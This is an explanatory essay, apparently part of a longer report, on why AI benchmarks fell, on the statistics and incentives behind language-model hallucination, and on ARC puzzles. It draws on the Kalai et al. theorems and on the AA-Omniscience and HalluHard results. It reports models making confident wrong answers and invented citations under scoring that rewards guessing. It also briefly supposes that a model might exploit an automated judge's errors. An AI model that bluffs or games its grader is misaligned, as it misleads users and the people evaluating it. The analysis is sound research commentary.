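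Mathematics and computer use had much in common as training problems. A program can check whether an exact answer is correct or whether a file ended up in the right folder. Developers can produce practice tasks in large numbers, though computer tasks cost more to build. Models also succeeded occasionally from the start, so developers had successes to reward through reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the tests that AI had beaten as text-only, short, easy to grade and solvable by human experts. Such a list is easy to draw up after the fact, and this one appeared in May 2026, after AI had beaten most of the tests. Computer use also doesn't fit the description well, since the agent works from images and a task can take most of an hour.

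Wei's law, that AI will solve whatever is solvable and easy to verify, has a better claim to being a prediction. Wei published it in July 2025, the month Tier 4 launched, and it clearly covers problems with exact answers. But the law has no timetable. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* could see that a computer graded Tier 4, yet at one point they put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 at only 4%. Part of their error may come from the faulty problems, which Epoch AI had not yet removed when the first forecasts of this kind began.

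Letter counting met all of these conditions, yet the weakness persisted. One line of code checks the answer, Uzan and Pinter drew their questions from 175,000 strings, and GPT-4o was already right 89% of the time. But ChatGPT still got "cranberry" wrong 20 months after "strawberry" became famous. The most likely reason is that hardly any customers need the skill, so OpenAI put little work into it beyond the embarrassing example. That would fit the selection explanation well, but only OpenAI knows how much work it did.

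## Hallucination: the statistical floor under factual errors

Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot needs its facts to be right, but hallucination has persisted despite years of work on it. Part of the reason is statistical, since a model trained only to imitate text will state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true.

In the paper behind OpenAI's article on hallucination, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

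### Judging statements and generating them

The paper compares generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. It proves that generating is at least as hard, in the sense that a model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice its error rate when judging.

Formally, a finite set of plausible statements consists of valid statements, V, and errors, E. Training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The trained model is another distribution, p̂, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model produces statement x. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

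In the judging task, called Is-It-Valid, half of the statements come from p and the other half are errors picked evenly at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of statements it misjudges is err_iiv. The theorem is then:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

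The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements that the judge accepts. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives those statements and their share of real text. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match actual frequencies, and a small δ is a weak form of calibration.

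The proof deals separately with statements above and below the threshold of 1/|E|. If the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/|E|, the judge wrongly accepts it. This adds 1/(2|E|) to the judging error and more than 1/|E|, over twice as much, to the model's error rate.

Below the threshold, the judge rejects everything, so its only mistakes there are rejected valid statements. The share of real text below the threshold is twice the weight of these mistakes in the test, and the model's total probability for this region is within δ of that share. The model gives each valid statement there a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to the total, and the rest must come from errors.

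Suppose text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model's training sample included 800 of them. The model has memorised those 800 and guesses evenly among 365 dates for the other 200 people. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each memorised birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, well above the threshold, while each guess has a probability of 1/365,000, just below it. The judge is therefore wrong only about the 200 true birthdays missing from the training sample. These make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model gives the accepted statements 80% of its probability, which is also their share of real text, so δ is zero. The floor is 20% − 0.27%, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

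The theorem needs δ because some trivial models make no errors, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that recites random training documents. Both are bad at predicting text in general, and pretraining steers models away from them. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the mismatch. The argument does not depend on predicting one word at a time or on any particular model design.

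### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can judge sentences it has never seen. Birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, the OpenAI paper replaces the judging error with a quantity that someone could in principle count, the singleton rate:

sr = |S|/N

Here N is the number of training examples, and S is the set of questions answered exactly once in those examples, not counting "I don't know" as an answer.

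The Good–Turing estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, of which 50 belong to species she saw only once. The estimated chance that her next bird will be a new species is 50/1,000, or 5%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthday appears just once, then about 20% of future birthday statements will concern people whose birthday is not in the set. A model could have memorised the birthdays it saw once, so the errors fall on the missing ones.

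The paper proves that, with probability of at least 99%, any model trained on N examples of such facts satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

|E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday, and "min" takes the smallest such number across all questions. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about 0.55 and 0.50 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 points and the theorem gives no floor at all.

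The paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate. It memorises every answer in its data. On other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. So nobody can prove a much higher floor for this kind of fact.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already connected hallucination to Good–Turing estimation, under stricter assumptions. Its model generates text without a prompt. Each training document contains at most one fact, every such fact is true, and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Nothing in the data indicates which unseen statements are true, so all are equally likely. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 99%, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once, minus the model's miscalibration, minus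 300 times the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations, minus 7/√n, where n is the number of documents. The paper's example is posts about what somebody had for lunch. If half of these appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half the lunches it reports.

More data may not help much. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections, the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

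Despite the title of their paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their statistical floor also doesn't explain invented references, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Article titles usually appear many times in training data, on CVs and in publication indexes, so the floor for them should be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the titles.

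The 2025 theorem also covers judges that fail because the model is a poor fit for the task. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s, predict each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the "she" or "he" that decides it came too early in the sentence. The OpenAI paper proves that a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time on this pair of sentences. A better model removes that floor, but not the one under unseen birthdays.

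### What the inevitability theorem proves

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a stronger-sounding conclusion with a different argument. It treats a language model as a computable function that turns one string of text into another, and assumes that another computable function, f, gives the single correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

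The proof uses diagonalisation. The models at every stage of training form a list h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the possible inputs form a list s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The function f is defined so that f(s₀) differs from h₀(s₀), f(s₁) differs from h₁(s₁), and so on, which means every model on the list gets at least one input wrong. If f(sᵢ) is chosen to differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof works for any list that a computer could generate, including a list of one model, so the result applies to every computable model.

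The proof defines the correct answers as whatever the models fail to output. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model must be wrong about birthdays, court cases or anything else people ask about, and it gives no error rate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain mistakes on problems a model has the computational capacity to solve. They also note that their most general theorem doesn't apply to models that draw on outside knowledge such as a database, and that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

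Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but prove that the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily close to zero. This is possible because an infinite set of inputs can be extremely rare. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly any user would notice.

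The proof requires enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. Because it assumes no patterns in the correct answers, "enough" could mean data covering nearly every question people are likely to ask. The result is a good reason to stop blaming everyday errors on diagonalisation, but a model still cannot learn birthdays that are missing from its training data.

### The cost of abstaining

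In theory, a model can avoid the floor entirely by abstaining. The OpenAI paper describes a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know".

The model can also avoid the floor this way in the birthday example. If it answers "I don't know" about the 200 missing people, it makes no errors, but it imitates real text less accurately. It now gives all its probability to statements above the threshold, which make up only 80% of real text, so δ rises to 20% and cancels the floor.

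Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not stop a calibrated model from guessing. The model would learn to abstain about as often as the text does and guess the rest of the time. To stop the guessing, later training has to break the calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the work, that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

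The birthday example unrealistically assumes that the model can tell exactly which 200 birthdays it lacks. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that real models are much worse at separating their correct answers from their errors. Calibration doesn't guarantee this ability. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to withhold.

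A common measure of this ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues found that published results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

They then simulated a calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers, or 39 of the 75 per 100 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

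Some of the published AUROC results come from old models such as GPT-4, and Yona and colleagues present the limit as a conjecture. But Kalai and colleagues found a tradeoff in newer models too. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. The method was deliberately simple, so a better one might lose fewer correct answers.

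Yona and colleagues propose that models give doubtful answers and say they are doubtful, which would avoid much of what is lost by withholding them. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations. This partly redefines the term, but it also changes what users get, provided that the hedges match the model's actual uncertainty. A tester can check this by asking the same question again, since an uncertain model is likely to give a conflicting answer. Hedging does not help when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

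### Errors about information the model already has

People also say a model hallucinates when it misreports a document it was given or loses track of what happened earlier in a task. The singleton rate is irrelevant to these errors, because the model has the information it needs. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a source, since a system that can check its output against the source can filter out the mistakes. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 improved more on this kind of error than on errors about the outside world.

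*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests these failures separately. Each test specifies the true state of a small world, which part of it the model is shown, and which source takes priority if two conflict, so software can mark the answers without a human judge. The benchmark has 839 questions about grids of rooms with hazards such as fire and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about long records of an AI agent working at a computer's command line.

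Some questions ask for a value that is plainly visible, and others require the model to remember earlier states or predict the result of an action. On the uncertainty questions, the right answer may be that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Compound questions combine several sources. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning had the lowest overall error rate in all three settings:

| Type of question | Grids | Chess | Command line |
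|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is visible | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Remembering earlier states | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Cause and effect | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |
| Compound | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The best of these models now almost never misread visible information, though GPT-4o-mini still did so on 34.9% of the grid questions. The chess results suggest that many of the other errors come from too little reasoning. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of the chess questions wrong, including 85.4% of those that required it to keep track of a game without seeing the board. With extended reasoning, its overall error rate was 0.3%. It had evidently learned the rules but could not apply them reliably in a short answer.

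More reasoning did not always help. When Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned at length, its error rate on cause and effect in the grids rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. In one set of levels, it also did worse with an accurate notice board in view (42.0% wrong) than without one (28.4%). Liu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. Many people would call these reasoning errors rather than hallucinations, and they likely need a different remedy from a missing birthday.

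The uncertainty questions bear most directly on abstention. GPT-5.5 almost always recognised missing evidence in a tidy grid, but it got nearly a quarter of these questions wrong in a messy command-line record. An AI model wrote the command-line questions, and Liu and colleagues kept only those it had rated hard, so the error rate in ordinary work may be lower. Even so, a model that abstains well in a simple setting may not do so in a realistic one.

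### Which part is intrinsic

Training cannot teach a model a fact that follows no pattern and is missing from the data, so this ignorance is the intrinsic part of hallucination. Developers can add more data or let the model search the web, but some facts, such as unlisted birthdays, remain unavailable, and even the best possible model has to leave questions about them unanswered.

How often a model turns that ignorance into a confident falsehood depends partly on whether developers penalise wrong answers. Researchers have not settled how well a model can learn to tell a remembered fact from a plausible guess. No theorem discussed here limits that skill, but it seems hard to train. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts rather than getting better at recognising what they don't know. They also cite an experiment in which researchers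 trained models to confess to misbehaviour. The models learned to confess to intentional violations of safety rules but not to hallucinations, perhaps because a model cannot report an error it cannot detect.

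## Hallucination: how scoring rewards guessing

Because most benchmarks count only correct answers, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered nearly all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

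OpenAI argues that a few hallucination tests can't correct this while hundreds of ordinary evaluations reward guessing. Accuracy dominates leaderboards and model cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's results, so work on hallucination had to compete with efforts to raise accuracy.

### How the score gets into training

The same scoring can do more direct harm if developers use it as a training reward. Suppose a model attempts a factual question it is unsure about 16 times. It answers "I don't know" eight times, guesses correctly twice and guesses wrongly six times. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. Group relative policy optimisation then gives each correct guess a value of +0.875 and each wrong guess or abstention a value of −0.125. The values for the eight guesses add up to +1 and those for the eight abstentions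 to −1, so training makes the model guess more, even though three-quarters of its guesses were wrong.

Real training mixes many kinds of reward, so the effect may be weaker in practice. But *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites Song and colleagues (2025), who warn that reinforcement training can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

### Setting the price of a wrong answer

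OpenAI's remedy is to penalise confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty, as some standardised tests have long done. The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score:

p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering pay only above some confidence t, an examiner sets c/(1 + c) equal to t and solves for c:

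c = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% confident should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of zero. Ordinary grading sets the penalty c to zero, so answering is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right.

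With this penalty, the 16 attempts train the model to abstain instead of guess. The average reward is now (2 − 18)/16 = −1, so each abstention gets a value of +1, each correct guess +2 and each wrong guess −2. These values total −8 for the guesses and +8 for the abstentions. On SimpleQA, o4-mini would score −201 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56.

No single value of t suits every task. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that in coding, for instance, an attempt that might fail can still be useful, whereas an invented fact helps nobody. The rule also assumes that the model can estimate how likely it is to be right, which models do only moderately well.

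### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published a benchmark with this kind of penalty in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which an AI agent wrote from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The benchmark's index runs from −100 to 100. It gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which is the rule above with t set at 0.5.

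Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers/(wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, so it shows how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88% at its launch that month. Out of every 100 questions, it got 53 right and about 41 wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the other six or so. The 88% is the share of wrong answers among the 47 responses that were not correct, not among all 100.

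A low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard showed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably declined to answer most of the questions.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the original questions

The table tracks the three companies' models at high reasoning settings on the original 6,000 questions. The March figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Each figure marked "about" is calculated from the other two in its row.

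| Model | Date of record | Correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 42 |
| GPT-5 | March 2026 | 41% | 82% | about −8 |
| GPT-5.1 | March 2026 | 38% | 51% | about 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | 44% | 80% | about −1 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | about 86% | 20 |
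| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 46% | 60% | about 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 46% | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | about 73% | 43 |

Google's first improvement came between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when wrong answers fell from about 40 to 22 per 100 questions and correct answers fell by less than one. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, a model had to discard many correct answers to get rid of its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had more factual knowledge than its predecessor, which would have offset some of the loss of correct answers, but Gemini 3 Pro was clearly making many guesses that were unlikely to be right.

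The next improvement came with lower accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts Argon's accuracy five points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, with about 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. If the two models knew the same facts, Argon withheld about 20 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro would have given, and about a quarter of those would have been right. Withholding them improves the index score because the index weighs a wrong answer as heavily as a right one.

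The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models went down, up and down again. In April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had GPT-5.5 first for accuracy at 57%, but its index of 20 implies that it gave wrong answers to about 86% of the questions it didn't get right. GPT-5.1's hallucination rate had been 51%, though it had far less knowledge. A change in how readily the models answer is a simpler explanation than their ability to recognise their limits improving, worsening and improving again, which seems unlikely. The rate can also vary widely within a single model. GPT-5.2 got 38% right with a hallucination rate of 61% at medium reasoning effort, compared with 44% and 80% at the highest setting, so the extra reasoning produced more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

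Anthropic started with the most cautious models. At the benchmark's launch, its Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8. It answered 36% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 48%. Claude Fable 5.1 answers far more questions correctly but guesses more often when it lacks the answer. It still makes fewer errors, about 24 per 100 questions versus about 31 for Claude 4.1 Opus, because there are fewer questions it can't answer.

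In September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra were almost level on the index, at 42 and 43. Which one ranks higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Astra scores 63 and Argon 50, but the 3-point penalty lowers Astra to about 6 and Argon to about 28. Someone looking for leads to check might prefer Astra, but someone who can't check the answers should prefer Argon.

### The new questions and the 4% figure

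Artificial Analysis changed the test twice in the second half of 2026. In August, it replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the AI model that graded the answers, with GPT-5.6 Luna (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' scores moved by less than a point on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, so the new grader probably explains little of Google's improvement.

The October change mattered much more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the company removed saturated questions, which lowered most models' scores. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the new version. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% on these questions and answered 48% correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model, had a hallucination rate of 11% and answered 58% correctly. Claude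 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had hallucination rates of 50%. Opus 5.5's index of 48 implies that it answered about 65% correctly.

The safer measure of Google's progress since 2025 is the fall from 88% to 15%, which is still a very large improvement. Argon scored 15% on the original 6,000 questions and 4% a month later on the new set of 3,000. Removing questions that models had mastered shouldn't cause such a drop. Argon gave about 450 wrong answers on the original set and about 60 on the new one. If the new set came entirely from the original, the discarded half contained nearly 400 of Argon's errors, which is odd for questions that were supposedly too easy. Some of those questions may have been faulty, or the grading or the model may have changed. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely moved between the two sets, from 51% to 50%.

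Carbon is in some ways the more impressive result because it was ten points more accurate than Argon while giving only about five wrong answers per 100 questions. A model can therefore answer many questions correctly and still give few wrong answers. As of late October, however, Google had released Argon and Carbon only to selected users.

Abstention now also counts towards a headline score. In the Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. With these weights, for a model with Argon's results on the new questions, one more wrong answer lowers the index about as much as one more right answer raises it. Blind guesses no longer help a developer top this ranking, but they still help on the many benchmarks that count only accuracy.

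### Long answers with citations

People often want long answers with sources, and a model can get these wrong without ever facing a clear choice between guessing and abstaining. Fan and colleagues' HalluHard benchmark tests such answers with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second AI model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

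An automated judge then picks five claims from each answer, searches the web and reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For coding, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and a single one fails the whole response.

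In February 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% across the four subjects, compared with 60.0% without search. The rate for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning fell from 53.8% to 38.2% when the model could search.

These rates come from deliberately difficult, specialised questions, and the judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two people had checked, the judge agreed with them 97% of the time about whether a source was correct but only 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgements about support. The ranking of systems is probably more trustworthy than any exact percentage.

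Tests on well-documented subjects give much lower figures. OpenAI tested seven of its models, with browsing disabled, on LongFact, which asks for long answers about familiar concepts and objects, and found hallucination rates from about 1% to 10%. On FActScore, which checks biographies fact by fact, the rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. A developer could truthfully report a rate near 1% in the same period that outside researchers found one of 60%, because the two tests covered such different subjects.

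How often a model guesses on short questions is also a poor predictor of how often it hallucinates in long answers. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had hallucination rates of 91% and 60% on the short questions in AA-Omniscience, but without search their rates on the longer answers in HalluHard were 61.9% and 60.0%. Training a model to say "I don't know" may do little to prevent hallucinations in a long answer if the model doesn't detect that it has gone beyond its source.

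### What search, reasoning and caution achieve

Web search works very well for short factual questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with extended reasoning and search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are wrong. In long answers, search mainly improves the citations. On HalluHard's research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong or nonexistent source from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%.

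Search was less effective at making the claims match the sources. Opus 4.5's share of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Part of the cause was that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and much research is available mainly as PDFs. Fan and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic sources, which probably explains some of the gap. Better tools might therefore remove many of these errors without any change to the models.

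In some subjects, search did not help. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal cases was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, and Opus 4.5's rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search. Both increases are small enough to be noise.

Requiring citations makes false claims easier to find but doesn't prevent them, as the 60% rate without search shows. A bad citation can also affect later answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, and outside coding the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on.

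Extended reasoning can lower hallucination rates, but not consistently. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. For Opus 4.5, more effort made almost no difference. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

To see when models abstain, Fan and colleagues also asked them 350 short questions, some about things that didn't exist and others about real but obscure artworks and papers. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. A plausible reason is that a model's training data contains nothing about an invented painting but a little about an obscure real one, which makes the model more likely to guess. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with extended reasoning than without it, especially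 on obscure items, so reasoning may help a model detect when it has too little information to answer.

Chatbots also fail in other ways in ordinary use. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A penalty for guessing would not obviously prevent these errors, because a model may have good evidence for an outdated answer.

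### Invented cases in court

Lawyers continue to file documents that cite cases an AI model made up. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, attorneys submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, and the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions.

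These numbers need some caution because Voss's article is not a careful source. It gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis reports 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. The rise in cases does show that better models and widely available search had not stopped people from filing fabrications. Models did not necessarily become less reliable, since more lawyers may have used AI and more judges may have looked for invented citations.

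A fabricated case is also one of the easier hallucinations to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look it up. Some test designers have responded by penalizing such errors heavily. In a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### How much was a choice about scoring

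On short factual questions, much of the weakness came from developers' choices, even if none of them set out to build a model that bluffs. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, wrong answers on the original questions fell by about four-fifths, from 40 to 7.5 per 100, while correct answers fell by only about a tenth. We can't tell from the scores how Google did this, and it may have changed much more than the reward. But wrong answers would not have fallen so quickly if the cause were a limit on what models can learn, and the swings in OpenAI's results suggest that developers can change how often a model guesses from one release to the next.

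Penalizing false answers can only turn them into blank ones, without supplying the missing knowledge. Argon left about 42 of every 100 original questions without a full answer. Penalties also depend on the model's ability to distinguish recall from guessing, which is weakest for obscure facts, where people most need the warning.

Claims that misstate a source remain the hardest part to fix. The scoring rule for them is obvious, but someone has to show that a claim is wrong before penalizing it, and that takes far more work than comparing a short answer with a key. Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed around ten hours to check ten responses. Their automated judge is much faster, but it disagrees with people about whether a source supports what the model wrote on about one claim in eight. A model trained to satisfy the judge could learn to exploit those mistakes.

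## Abstract puzzles: the ARC benchmarks from 2019 to 2026

Answers to ARC puzzles are easy to check, but AI systems failed most of the puzzles for five years. Then, in about two years, they reached near-perfect scores on three successive ARC benchmarks.

### A small ARC puzzle

When François Chollet introduced the first benchmark, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not how many it already has. Each puzzle typically gives three pairs of grids that follow one rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, which software stores as digits. In this invented puzzle, 0 is an empty cell, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

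```
Example 1          Example 2          Example 3          Test
3 0 0    3 3 3     0 0 0    0 6 0     0 0 6    0 0 6     6 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     0 6 0 -> 0 6 0     0 0 0 -> 0 0 6     0 0 3 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 6 0     0 3 0    3 3 6     0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

A green cell turns its whole row green, and a magenta cell turns its whole column magenta. The cell where the two cross is magenta, as Example 3 shows. The answer is therefore a magenta left column, with green in the other two cells of the middle row.

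Every ARC puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old solutions doesn't help. The rules rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and small-number arithmetic, which children typically have by age four. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

### Five years of low scores

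The first ARC contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Contests in 2022 and 2023 offered $100,000 each. In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation. Its contest that year offered more than $1 million and drew 1,430 teams. ARC Prize (2024) announced that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives 53.5% as the score of the contest's breakthrough method.

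During the same years, developers trained language models on far more data with far more computation. Scores on most other benchmarks climbed, but the extra training helped little on ARC. According to the foundation, this is because a model that answers immediately can only recall and blend patterns from its training, which doesn't help when every puzzle has a new rule.

Another possibility is that the large laboratories weren't trying. A $20,000 prize is tiny next to the cost of training a leading model. The first good evidence of commercial effort comes from 2024, when ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to ARC, and it had heard of internal projects at several large companies. The five years of failure are therefore good evidence that general scaling didn't solve ARC, but we can't infer much from them about what a determined laboratory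 could have done.

That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 achieved what the foundation called a breakthrough score on ARC-AGI-1. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5%.

### How the successful methods work

The 2020 winner used program search. The programmer writes a library of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or filling a row. The software then runs combinations of these operations on the examples and keeps any that reproduce every output. On the puzzle above, "fill the row of each green cell, then fill the column of each magenta cell" would pass. The reverse order would leave the crossing green and fail Example 3.

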